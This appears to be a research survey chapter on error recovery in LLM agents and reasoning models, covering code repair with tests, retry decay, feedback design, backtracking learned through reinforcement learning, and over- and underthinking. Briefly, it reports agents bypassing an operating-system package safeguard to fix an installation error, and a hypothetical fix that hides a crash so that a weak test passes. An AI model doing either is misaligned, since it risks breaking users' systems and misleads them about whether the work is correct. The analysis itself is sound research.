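A command-line error usually comes with a message that names the problem, and the failed command has often changed nothing. An agent that lacks permission to run its own script can grant the permission and try again, but it usually cannot repair a server that does not respond. The low recovery rate for network errors therefore partly reflects errors that no agent could fix, where the right response would be to stop and report the problem.

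These results also show that the wording of an error doesn't reliably indicate whether an agent can recover from it. Woo and colleagues' rules classify "permission denied" as unrecoverable, but Snorkel's agents recovered from one version of it almost every time.

Some of the recoveries are questionable. Agents typically fixed one installation error by using an option that overrides a safeguard protecting the operating system's Python packages. This does little harm in a disposable test environment, but on a user's computer it could break other programs.

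Snorkel AI concludes that successful runs differ from failed ones in how often agents recover from errors, not in how well they avoid them. Agents recovered from 95.0 percent of errors in successful runs and 73.5 percent in failed ones. But failed runs also contained about 30 percent more errors, and part of the recovery gap follows by definition, because an unrecovered error that ends a run makes that run a failure. The "fatal" and "recovered" labels also overlap without explanation. For the model Nemotron 3 Nano, 42.0 percent of errors count as fatal and 70.2 percent as recovered.

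### Repairing code with a failing test

In programming, much of the useful feedback comes from tests, which run part of a program and compare the result with the expected one. Suppose a shop's software has a test that loads an order with items costing 5 and 7 dollars and checks that the invoice total is 12. The test crashes, and its output shows that line 40 of `invoice.py` tried to read a field called `price` that was missing.

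A coding agent opens the file and sees that line 40 reads the price of each item. It searches for the code that creates the items and finds that the order loader now names the field `unit_price`. The agent corrects the loader and reruns the test, which passes. It then runs the project's other tests to check that nothing else depended on the new name.

The output pointed to line 40, where the program crashed, but the mistake was in the loader. An agent that looked only at line 40 might make the program treat a missing price as zero, which would stop the crash but produce a total of 0. This test would still fail because it requires a total of 12, so the agent would have another chance to find the cause. A weaker test that checked only whether the program produced an invoice would pass, and the shop would send out invoices with a total of 0.

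In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) give a small example of a test that covers too little. A Qwen model wrote code for 15 programming problems and could see the result of one test for each. All 15 programs passed that test, but one failed the full set of hidden tests. Because the model saw no failure, better error messages could not have helped it.

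Poor tests can be worse than none. In *ExecCritic* (2026), one agent wrote tests and another used the results to revise its fixes for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench. Both agents used Qwen models. The table shows how many problems the repair agent solved after training. The 64.6 percent figure is calculated from differences reported in the paper.

| Source of the tests | Problems solved |
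|---|---|
| No tests | 68.3% |
| Test writer before training | 64.6% |
| Test writer after training | 72.6% |
| Oracle tests | 77.6% |

Tests from the untrained writer lowered the success rate by almost four points, presumably because some led the agent to change repairs that were already correct. Huang and colleagues found the same kind of harm when models reviewed their own answers. The gap between the last two rows suggests that the trained writer's tests still missed or misrepresented some faults.

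### Repair over successive attempts

If a repair fails, the agent can read the new error and try again. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven models up to four chances to repair short Python programs. After each failure, the model received the problem, its previous code and the error message. Pass rates rose by 4.9 to 17.1 points on one set of problems and 16.0 to 30.0 points on another. Most of the gain came from the first two repairs.

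Later repairs have fewer problems left to solve, so a fairer measure is the share of the remaining problems that each one solves. These figures come from Arimbur's results on 257 problems:

| Model | Repair 1 | Repair 2 | Repair 3 | Repair 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 8% | 4% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58% | 23% | 4% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% | 38% | 19% | 6% |

The repair rate also depended on the type of error. Models repaired about 77 percent of undefined-name errors, but only about 45 percent of errors in which the code ran and gave a wrong result. An error message can identify the undefined name, whereas a wrong result shows only that the reasoning failed somewhere.

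The same tests supplied the feedback and determined the score, so the process stopped as soon as the program passed, and a model could never break a program that had already passed. A coding agent that must rely on its own tests lacks this protection.

Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, describe the decline with a formula. The effectiveness of attempt $t$ is

$$E(t) = E_0 e^{-\lambda t}$$

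where $E_0$ is the initial effectiveness and $\lambda$ is the rate of decay. The number of attempts before effectiveness has fallen by $\theta$ percent is then

$$t_\theta = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\left(\frac{100}{100-\theta}\right)$$

For Qwen2.5-Coder, $\lambda$ is 0.46, so the model loses 80 percent of its debugging ability after about 3.5 attempts, which the paper rounds up to 4. For GPT-3.5-turbo, $\lambda$ is 1.33, and the rounded number is 2 attempts. Across 18 models, Adnan and Kuhn conclude that most lose 60 to 80 percent of their debugging ability within two or three attempts.

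That conclusion is too strong. The paper defines $E_0$ as the share of problems solved before any debugging, so the formula compares repairing code with writing it. Each curve is based on at most six attempts. The text and the results table also give different decay rates for some models, such as 0.330 and 0.474 for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B.

The success rate can also fall from one attempt to the next without a loss of ability. Suppose a model has an 80 percent chance of fixing each of 50 problems on every attempt, and no chance of fixing another 50. It will fix 40 percent of the problems on the first attempt, 13 percent of the rest on the second and 3 percent on the third, because the problems it can't fix make up a growing share of those left. Still, some models seem to get stuck. When Adnan and Kuhn cleared the conversation partway through but kept the limit of six attempts, Llama 3.1 8B's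 final score rose from 72.6 to 82.3 percent.

The success rate of successive attempts can decline much more slowly on larger repairs. *EvidenT* (2026) had agents repair software packages that failed to build, with a new build after each attempt. GPT-5-mini repaired 28.8 percent of the packages when it had one attempt, 43.4 percent with two and 53.9 percent with three. If these results are treated as stages of the same process, the second attempt repaired 21 percent of the remaining packages and the third 19 percent. One likely reason is that a build often stops at the first problem, so fixing it gives the agent new information about the next one. A fixed limit of two or three repair attempts may suit short programs but end this kind of work too early.

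### What the feedback has to contain

Two studies from 2026 seem to conflict on whether detailed feedback is worth the effort. Ray and Goyal used 50 short text games in which the model submitted a plan of up to four commands. If the game rejected a command, the model received feedback and submitted a new plan, up to four plans in total.

In one game the model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork, but the chest was already open. The basic error message said only that the command was not admissible. A fuller message identified the rejected command, and the fullest added a list of up to 12 commands the game would accept at that point. With the list, the model replaced the faulty commands and won.

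| Feedback | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, games won | Llama-3.1-8B, games won |
|---|---|---|
| Basic error message | 14 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Location and rejected command | 18 | 9 |
| Location, rejected command and alternatives, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| The same information in labelled fields | 36 | 29 |

The list of alternatives produced most of the gain, and the format made almost no difference. More attempts did not make up for missing information. In 15 of the games, doubling the limit from four plans to eight produced no extra wins with the basic message. But the list sometimes contained the command needed to win, as it did for the spork, so part of the gain may come from revealing the answer. Also, few real tools can list every valid next action.

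*What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?* (Prokopiou, Aidinis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on turning questions into Cypher, a query language for graph databases. After a query failed, the model received either the database's raw error message or hints from a language model that had compared the query with the schema, a list of the kinds of data in the database. Across 1,917 failed queries, the revised query returned exactly the right result 19.9 percent of the time with raw errors and 20.9 percent with hints.

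The two results are compatible because the models started with different information. In the Cypher study, every correction prompt contained the schema and the earlier attempts. If a query used a label that did not exist, the model could find the valid labels in the schema, so the hints mostly repeated available information. In the text games, a model given only the basic message had to guess which commands the game would accept. Panthi and Abdelfattah's experiments on quiet failures fit the same pattern, since a list of suitable tools helped their agents but naming the broken rule did not. Researchers could test this explanation directly by removing the schema from the Cypher prompts and checking whether the hints became useful.

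The Cypher results also show the limits of a simple failure signal, which made the models keep trying until a query returned data but did not indicate whether the data was correct. Prokopiou and colleagues report that their full system recovered 91.7 percent of failed queries, counting any query that returned some data as recovered. Only about a fifth of the corrected queries returned exactly the right data.

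Feedback may improve retries for reasons other than its diagnosis of the failure. In *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026), models wrote programs to control robots and tried again after 252 failures. Feedback from a different episode, or a fixed template for the task, led to about as many recoveries as feedback on the actual failure, and all three worked better than a plain retry. In a separate test, putting fixed guidance in the prompt from the start achieved about the same overall success with fewer tokens per solved task. An experiment on error messages therefore needs a comparison group that receives the same general advice before its first attempt.

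## Backtracking in models trained to reason

Reasoning models also change their approach without any external sign of an error, sometimes after writing "Wait". Researchers disagree about how models learn to do this and how often it corrects a mistake.

### How a reward for answers can teach backtracking

The usual starting point is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The paper *DeepSeek-R1* (first released in January 2025) describes how the company trained it from a base model, which has learned to continue text but has had no further training. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, software scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score depended only on whether the final answer was right and whether the response had the required format, and nobody showed the model how to reason.

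The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several responses to the same question. DeepSeek sampled 16 at a time. If response $i$ has reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Training raises the probability of the tokens in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. For example, 4 of the 16 responses might backtrack from an early mistake, with 3 of those 4 reaching the right answer, compared with 3 of the other 12. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, each right response has an advantage of 1.29 and each wrong one −0.77. The advantage averages +0.77 for the responses that backtrack and −0.26 for the rest, so training makes backtracking more common even though the reward depends only on the final answer.

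This form of reinforcement learning can reinforce backtracking only if some responses already backtrack. It also gives all the tokens in a response the same advantage, so a pointless "let me double-check" in a correct response becomes more likely along with the steps that mattered.

During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, and its use of reflective words such as "verify" and "check" rose five- to sevenfold. Partway through, while working on an equation with nested square roots, the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again from the original equation. DeepSeek presents this "aha moment" as a sign that the model had developed a new way of reasoning by itself.

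The timing makes that interpretation less certain. The word "wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. At about step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length, and responses became much longer. Some of the later spikes may simply be due to the longer responses.

### What base models already do

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave 500 mathematics questions to the base model of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The base model already produced a fair number of reflections, such as "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." Nearly all the other base models they tested also produced reflections. DeepSeek-R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, but its responses with reflections were not necessarily more accurate than those without.

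Liu and colleagues also found a bias in GRPO that makes wrong responses longer. GRPO divides each response's contribution by its length, so a long wrong response receives a smaller penalty per token than a short one. In the example above, the penalty of 0.77 comes to 0.00077 per token in a 1,000-token response and about 0.00019 in a 4,000-token response. An increase in response length is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to reconsider.

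Reinforcement learning can make a model much more accurate without making the word "wait" common in its output. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 reinforcement-learning runs that started from base models that almost never wrote "wait". Accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems, rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the runs the models still almost never used the word. One Qwen model with 32 billion parameters went from 10.8 to 91.4 percent (the prompt format had lowered the first score) and wrote "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens.

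Most of the models that used "wait" learned it from their training data. In OLMo-3, whose developers released every stage of its training, use of the word rose from 0.04 to 4.03 per 1,000 tokens during a middle stage whose data included written reasoning. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate from 4.9 to 12.4. But when Kou and colleagues taught another model to write "wait" and then trained it with their own version of GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, the word disappeared while accuracy rose from 41.0 to 77.6 percent.

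These runs used models of at most 32 billion parameters, far smaller than DeepSeek's, and they tracked a word rather than a behaviour. A model can try one approach after another without saying that it is switching. The 2025 paper *Understanding Aha Moments* cites a replication of DeepSeek's training in which the model learned complex self-correction but never adopted the "Wait, wait" tone.

### Habits that make training work

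If reinforcement learning can only amplify what a model already does, how much a model gains should depend on its behavior before training. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy et al., 2025) tested this with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For instance, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. After identical training, Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60 percent accuracy, while Llama-3.2-3B, a model of similar size, reached about 30 percent.

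Before training, Qwen already backtracked and checked its work much more often than Llama. It also set subgoals and worked backwards from the target more often. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone cannot show that these habits caused the gap. The researchers therefore trained Llama on worked Countdown solutions that contained backtracking and the other behaviours, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama then matched or outperformed Qwen.

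Two controls make this result persuasive. Llama gained almost nothing when the examples contained only filler of the same length, so the extra text was not the reason for the improvement. It did just as well when every example reached a wrong answer, which suggests that it learned a way of searching rather than correct solutions. The examples came from the same game as the test, but Llama also matched Qwen's improvement after further training on mathematical web pages selected for these habits. *SkillFactory*, a later method, doesn't need a stronger model as a teacher. It rearranges a model's own responses into examples of skills such as backtracking, then trains the model on them before reinforcement learning.

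These results are compatible with the disappearance of "wait". Late in training, Qwen still tried solutions in turn until one worked, but it no longer wrote comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high".

### Controlled experiments on Countdown and Sudoku

Puzzles suit controlled experiments because a program can generate the whole search, including dead ends. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on Countdown and Sudoku. For Countdown, they ran a depth-first search, which follows one route to its end, then goes back to the last choice and tries the next option. The search solved 57 percent of 500,000 puzzles.

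The backtracking model, with 17 million parameters, learned from the full search records. The direct model, of the same size, learned only the correct routes from the 285,000 solved puzzles. At test time, the backtracking model wrote one long search, while the direct model made many independent attempts and succeeded if any of them was right. The comparison used 200 new puzzles and equal amounts of computation.

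The direct model did better on Countdown and the backtracking model did better on Sudoku, partly because Sudoku requires a much deeper search, in which one early mistake spoils everything after it. The quality of the demonstrations also mattered. On Countdown, the backtracking model copied the program's wasteful detours, and enlarging it from 3 million to 144 million parameters didn't help because it was already close to the limit set by its demonstrations. The Sudoku program solved 98 percent of its puzzles, which left the model plenty to learn. When the researchers shortened the Countdown demonstrations by leaving out one intermediate step, the backtracking model caught up with the direct one.

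After reinforcement learning on Countdown, the backtracking model's accuracy rose to nearly 70 percent, above that of the program it had learned from, and its searches began to differ from the program's. The direct model's first attempts improved greatly, solving about 41 percent of problems (the paper gives both 42.5 percent and 82 of 200), but its attempts became so similar that further attempts helped little.

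Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, trained general-purpose models on worked solutions with different numbers of backtracks, then applied reinforcement learning. In each backtrack, the solution enters a wrong branch, returns to the last valid choice and continues. The table gives the models' final accuracy in percent. "Medium" means two backtracks and "high" means three, except in Sudoku, where they mean five and ten. Arc-1D consists of short pattern puzzles.

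| Task | Model | None | One | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc-1D | Qwen2.5-3B | 90.1 | 86.9 | 86.1 | 84.8 |
| Arc-1D | Qwen2.5-7B | 94.1 | 92.1 | 89.3 | 91.4 |
| Arc-1D | Llama3.2-3B | 91.5 | 85.3 | 87.2 | 82.6 |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5-3B | 38.9 | 69.7 | 60.8 | 32.4 |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 59.4 | 57.7 | 31.4 |
| Countdown | Llama3.2-3B | 37.6 | 63.0 | 48.2 | 44.4 |
| Sudoku | Qwen2.5-3B | 14.4 | 0.0 | 28.9 | 0.0 |
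| Sudoku | Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8 | 20.8 | 32.1 | 28.0 |
| Sudoku | Llama3.2-3B | 9.6 | 23.4 | 25.2 | 26.9 |

Cai and colleagues conclude that harder tasks call for more backtracking in the examples. The Countdown results are convincing, since all three models scored highest with one backtrack, more than 20 points above their scores with none. The Sudoku results are weaker evidence. Qwen2.5-3B scored 14.4 percent with no backtracks but zero with one and with ten, which looks like a training collapse rather than an effect of the examples. For Llama, they call ten backtracks markedly better than five, but the difference is only 1.7 points. Three tasks are also very few to support a general rule about difficulty.

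The two studies' results on Countdown seem to conflict because they made different comparisons. Qin and colleagues found that backtracking did worse when the models had only imitated examples and the direct model could make many attempts. After reinforcement learning had refined the search, the backtracking models in both studies solved far more puzzles in one response than the direct models did.

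### A proof about dead ends

In *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, Wei and Kim (2026) prove that, in a simplified setting, training on perfect solutions does not teach backtracking. They treat reasoning as a walk through a graph. From the start, the model reaches a fork with $W$ branches, only one of which leads to the target. Each branch is a chain of $K$ "diamonds", which are pairs of points joined by $L$ parallel edges. The parallel edges represent equivalent ways of doing the same step. Beyond the fork, the model can cross every edge in both directions.

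In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples, which here are the shortest correct paths. It learns from them to go forward with certainty. Because these paths never move backwards, training doesn't change how the model chooses on the way back from a dead end, where it still picks at random among the available edges.

Coming back to a diamond, the model first faces $L$ edges that lead back and one that leads forward again. On the other side it faces one edge that leads back and $L$ that lead forward. Its chance of backing through one diamond without turning round is therefore

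$$\frac{L}{L+1}\cdot\frac{1}{L+1} = \frac{L}{(L+1)^2}$$

To leave the branch, it must back through $K$ diamonds in a row. If it turns round even once, it walks all the way to the dead end again, because its forward moves are now certain. With $L=5$ and $K=15$, the chance of getting out on any one try is about 1 in 7 trillion. Wei and Kim estimate that the whole search takes on the order of $WL^K$ steps on average.

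The reinforcement learning reward is 1 for reaching the target, minus a penalty for the length of the walk. Turning round in the middle of a retreat makes the walk longer, so the model learns to keep moving in the same direction. The expected search length is then on the order of $WK$ steps. In a simulation with 15 branches of 15 diamonds, the search length fell to 900 steps.

The proof depends on strong assumptions:

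- The base model knows the graph exactly.
- Each choice depends only on the edge the model has just crossed. It has no memory of the branches it has tried and no knowledge of which leaf is the target.
- At the fork, the model always chooses a branch at random.
- Training follows the exact average gradient (for reinforcement learning, only its sign), without the noise of real samples.

In this setting, the length penalty provides the entire training signal. Every walk continues until it reaches the target, so all walks earn the same reward of 1 before the penalty and differ only in length. Wei and Kim expect a limit on the number of steps to have the same effect, but they do not prove it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained with such a limit but no length penalty, so the theorem does not strictly cover it.

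The result also depends more on the examples than on the training method. A base model trained to imitate the reinforcement-trained model's walks, including the wrong branches, becomes just as efficient. Memory also closes most of the gap, since the model trained on perfect solutions needs only about $WKL$ steps if outside software stops it from repeating a move. A real language model can read its earlier attempts in its context, so learning only from perfect solutions probably hurts it less than the exponential penalty suggests.

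### Changes of mind inside a model

Backtracking can also occur in a model that writes no reasoning. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) studied Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly and can produce an answer after any pass. They gave it 260 multiple-choice questions with four options each and recorded which answer it ranked highest after each of 30 passes. They counted a backtrack when the model ranked one answer highest for at least three passes in a row, later ranked another highest for at least three, and ended on the second.

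The model backtracked in 32 percent of cases, and its accuracy was 34 percent higher in those cases than in the others. The paper does not state whether this is a relative difference or a difference in percentage points, but its other figures suggest it is relative. The model ended on the right answer in 52 percent of backtracks. If its accuracy in the cases with backtracking was roughly the same, a gap of 34 points would put its accuracy in the other cases at 18 percent, which is worse than guessing. A relative difference would put it at about 39 percent, a gap of 13 points.

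Cui and Ye's comparison does not establish their claim that the model is more accurate because it revises, since the cases with and without backtracking involve different questions. The model may revise when it knows enough to eventually reach the correct answer, and keep its first answer when it knows nothing.

The counts may also leave out harmful changes, in which the model abandoned a correct answer. In 72 percent of backtracks the model abandoned the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, in 22 percent the next closest, and in 6 percent the least close. These shares add up to 100 percent, leaving no backtracks from the correct answer. Since the model is wrong so often, the breakdown probably omits such cases. If the accuracy comparison omits them too, it makes backtracking look more helpful than it is.

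A fairer test would compare the model's preferred answer to every question after, for example, 5 passes and 30 passes, and count changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong. That would measure the benefit of further computation, but isolating the effect of backtracking requires causing or preventing it. Cui and Ye varied only the answer options. The model's preferences took 54 percent more passes to settle when the wrong options were plausible than when they were absurd, and when no option was correct, its probabilities stayed spread out through all 30 passes. This shows that harder choices prolong the search, but not that changing answers improves the result.

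Researchers can intervene more directly by changing a model's internal activations. They record the activations just before the model backtracks and subtract the average at other moments to get a direction in activation space. Adding this direction while the model runs should make it backtrack more, and subtracting it should make it backtrack less. Researchers have to report accuracy as well as the amount of backtracking, since the direction might control only how often the model writes "wait". They also need to compare the results with those from random directions of the same size, because any large disturbance can change what a model does.

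### Counting changed answers

The direct way to distinguish actual corrections from text that only sounds like correction is to record each answer the model reaches and check whether it changes. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, used this method on eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-R1. They collected 3,427 responses from each model on five sets of mathematics problems. A language model marked every line that contained a candidate answer, and human reviewers judged 94 percent of a sample of its markings correct. The study defined a reflection as the text between one candidate answer and the next.

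More than 90 percent of reflections did not change the answer. For most models and problem sets, fewer than 2 percent corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first candidate answer made up 16.8 to 47.8 percent of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 2 percent figure understates how often reflections correct wrong answers, because most reflections followed an answer that was already right. A correction rate should be a share of the wrong answers, just as a recovery rate is a share of the errors. For example, if a model's first answer is right 80 percent of the time and its final answer is right 83 percent of the time, its reflections have fixed a net 15 percent of the wrong answers.

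Kang and colleagues also count only reflections that come after the first candidate answer. If a model abandons two failed methods and then finds the solution, it has backtracked twice, but the study records no corrective reflections. Models reached their first candidate answer later on harder problems, so the count left out more of their reasoning. The study therefore shows that models rarely overturn an answer once they have reached it, but it doesn't measure how often they recover from a failed method before reaching one.

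Training on reflections helped mainly by making the models' first answers more accurate. The researchers cut reasoning examples off after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, then trained two models separately on equal amounts of each kind. The models trained on the longest examples scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and later corrections for 0.3.

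d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of method rather than changes of answer. They trained Qwen and Llama models with GRPO on mathematics, crosswords and sliding-block puzzles, and had GPT-4o label more than a million responses from different points in the training. Only about 6.3 percent contained a shift in reasoning, and those were usually less accurate than the rest. This is the opposite of the association in Huginn, and it has the same weakness, since models may change method more often on problems that are going badly. The training also achieved little (the smallest model rose from 31 to 35 percent on MATH-500), so the result may not hold for strong reasoning models.

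Their experiment with prompted shifts comes closer to a causal test. After the model's first response, they asked again with an added sentence telling it to reconsider. When the model had been uncertain the first time, measured by how widely it spread its probability over possible next tokens, this raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 8.41 points. Spontaneous shifts were not reliably helpful, even when the model was uncertain. Whether models reconsider too rarely or too often is a separate question from whether they are actually reconsidering when they write "wait".

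Using a language model to label the shifts has its own risk: even if its errors matter little for single labels, they can reverse a trend if they cluster at one end of it. Kou and colleagues asked human experts and two language models which of 60 sentences from OLMo-3, taken before and after reinforcement learning, revised an earlier step. By the experts' labels, the revision rate rose from 1.3 to 15.9 percent. By one language model's labels, it fell from 26.0 to 12.9 percent, although that model agreed reasonably well with the experts on individual sentences (kappa 0.64). The other model's labels showed a rise.

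### Recovery from inserted thoughts

Experimenters can also plant a bad thought in the model's reasoning and see whether it recovers, the counterpart of injecting a fault into an agent's tools. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025), the researchers begin the model's reasoning with an unhelpful thought and let it continue from there. The model can still reject the thought, because its reasoning remains open. They then compare accuracy with and without the insertion:

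$$\text{loss} = \text{accuracy without the thought} - \text{accuracy with it}$$

A loss of zero means that the model recovers often enough to do as well as before. The measure ignores wording, so a model gets full credit for dropping the thought without comment but none for writing "wait" and then following the thought anyway. The thought may be one the model would never have produced, as in Tsui's test of the blind spot, which reasoning models mostly passed.

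Kou and colleagues planted arithmetic errors in correct solutions, but measured only whether the model reacted. They counted how often "wait" appeared within two sentences of the error, and how often at the same point in the original solution.

| OLMo-3 | After an error | After a correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 19.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% |

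The share of errors that the model detected rose with training from about 34 to 65 percent, corrected for false alarms in the same way as Kraishan's results. So the word does carry information about errors in this model, and more after training. But it also follows a quarter of the correct steps, and the test stops before the model has fixed anything.

### From written reasoning to actions

It is largely unknown whether models that learn to backtrack in written reasoning also backtrack when they act in an environment. The training experiments described above all take place in text. Cai and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on one kind of puzzle can improve performance on another. Training on Countdown, for example, helped with geometry. But those models had not trained on the backtracking examples, and on most tasks they reasoned without backtracking, so the improvement does not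 show that backtracking transfers.

The closest evidence from agents is Kraishan's finding that reasoning variants changed their next action after a fault more often than ordinary variants did, but recovered no more often. Perhaps the habit of trying something else transfers more easily than the ability to choose something better. However, the two kinds of variant may differ in more than their training to reason.

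Backtracking learned in written reasoning will probably transfer imperfectly to agents. In Countdown, a model returns to an earlier choice by writing the original numbers again, which restores the position exactly. Wei and Kim's graph has the same property, since walking down a branch never alters it. An agent that has edited six files has to find and reverse its own changes before it can start again from the same place. Reinforcement learning on written answers neither rewards that work nor penalises a model for trying a route that cannot be undone.

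A direct test would compare a model before and after its training to reason by starting both versions from the same saved environment, just after an error, and checking whether each repairs the environment and completes the task. It should score the written reasoning separately from the actions, because an agent can reject a plan in its reasoning without deleting the files the plan produced.

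## Too little and too much reconsideration

A model that can change course may do so too early or too late. Underthinking means leaving a promising line of reasoning before following it through. Overthinking means continuing to reason after it has stopped helping. This only wastes effort if the model already has the right answer and keeps it, but it does harm if the model then abandons that answer. Agents can also stop thinking and take an action to find out more.

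### Leaving a promising line too early

In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "underthinking" for models that resemble OpenAI's o1. They gave QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 hard mathematics and science questions and had a language model divide each response into "thoughts", stretches of reasoning that follow one approach. Words such as "alternatively" often mark a switch between thoughts. Wrong responses had 225 percent more tokens and 418 percent more switches than right ones.

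Hard problems produce both more switches and more wrong answers, and a model that hasn't found a promising approach should try others, so these figures don't show that the models switched too soon. The researchers therefore checked whether the abandoned thoughts could have worked. They gave two other reasoning models each thought along with the correct answer, and counted a thought as correct if either model reported full confidence that it led to that answer. More than 70 percent of wrong responses contained at least one correct thought.

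In one wrong response, QwQ went through 25 thoughts. The first recognised that the equations in the problem described ellipses, which was a good start, but the model dropped it and eventually guessed. The underthinking score measures how much of a response comes after such a start:

$$\xi = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\frac{T_i - C_i}{T_i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of wrong responses, $T_i$ is the number of tokens in response $i$, and $C_i$ is the number of tokens up to the end of its first correct thought. In the ellipse example, $T_i$ is 7,681 and $C_i$ is 411, so the score is 0.946. A response with no correct thought scores zero, because the model had none to abandon.

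The 70 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. When Wang and colleagues tested the judging models on thoughts whose outcome they knew, the judges accepted 18 percent of those that led to wrong answers. If such mistakes were independent, a response with six worthless thoughts would have a 70 percent chance of containing at least one that the judges accepted:

$$1 - 0.818^6 \approx 0.70$$

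The judges could also see the correct answer, so they may have found a way forward that the original model would have missed.

### Making a model persist

A better test is to make the model switch less often and see whether its accuracy rises. Wang and colleagues did this by changing the logits, the scores a model converts into probabilities for the next token. For the first 600 tokens of each thought, they subtracted 3 from the logits of words that signal a switch. This divides the odds of such a word by $e^3$, or about 20.

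| Model and test | Switching words per response | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview, AIME 2024 | 16.1 → 13.9 | 38.3% → 44.1% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, GPQA Diamond | 21.1 → 7.3 | 57.6% → 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | 8.2 → 4.5 | 61.4% → 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 13.8 → 5.7 | 73.8% → 74.8% |

Accuracy rose in every row, so some of the switches were probably premature. But the largest gain came with the smallest reduction in switching. DeepSeek-R1 gained only one point when it used fewer than half as many switching words, so most of its switches evidently did little harm. Simply telling DeepSeek-R1 to complete every idea lowered its accuracy to 72.4 percent.

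The penalty discourages good switches as well as bad ones. *SmartSwitch* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tries to prevent only the bad ones. When the model writes a cue such as "Alternatively", a separate model trained to grade reasoning scores the abandoned thought. If the score is above 0.7, the software deletes the switch, adds a sentence encouraging the model to explore the idea further, and lets it continue from there.

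This raised the accuracy of all five models tested on all five sets of mathematics problems. QwQ-32B went from 63.3 to 73.3 percent on AIME 2025. The paper describes its scores as averages over 32 responses per problem, but every SmartSwitch score on the AIME and AMC contests corresponds to a whole number of problems solved. Such averages would rarely produce that pattern. If the scores come from one attempt per problem, QwQ's gain is three problems out of 30. Part of the gain may come from the grader's knowledge of mathematics rather than from persistence.

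Zhang and colleagues measure underthinking more simply, by counting the thoughts shorter than a chosen length $L$:

$$UF_L = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\left[\,|T_i| < L\,\right]$$

where $M$ is the number of thoughts and $|T_i|$ the length of thought $i$ in tokens. This is cheap to compute, but it also counts bad ideas that the model was right to drop after a sentence.

### Continuing past the right answer

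To find out when a model first has the right answer, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, cut its reasoning off after each line and add a fixed ending that forces it to answer at once. Let $z_i$ be 1 if the forced answer after line $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong, with $z_0$ the answer given without any reasoning and $z_N$ the final answer. If the model is right before the end, then

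$$z_N = 1 \Rightarrow \text{wasteful overthinking}, \qquad z_N = 0 \Rightarrow \text{harmful overthinking}$$

The harm rate is the share of all questions on which the model was right at some point but finished wrong.

| Model and test | Right at the end | Right at some point | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |
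| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% |

On AIME 2025, Qwen3 wrote 372.5 lines on average, but would have needed only 29.9 if it had stopped at the first right answer. Caldarella and colleagues conclude that stopping at the right time would help more than further reasoning. But only someone who already knows the answer can stop a model at that point. The middle column is therefore an upper limit, like the scores in the self-correction studies that Huang and colleagues criticised for using the correct answers to decide when to stop.

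Luck also plays a part. GPQA questions have four options, and a model that switches between them over more than a hundred forced answers will probably hit the right one. Luck is unlikely to explain everything, because in tests with images, harm was more common on questions without answer options (24 percent of solved questions) than on multiple-choice ones (11 percent). AIME answers are whole numbers up to 999, so lucky guesses should be rarer there too.

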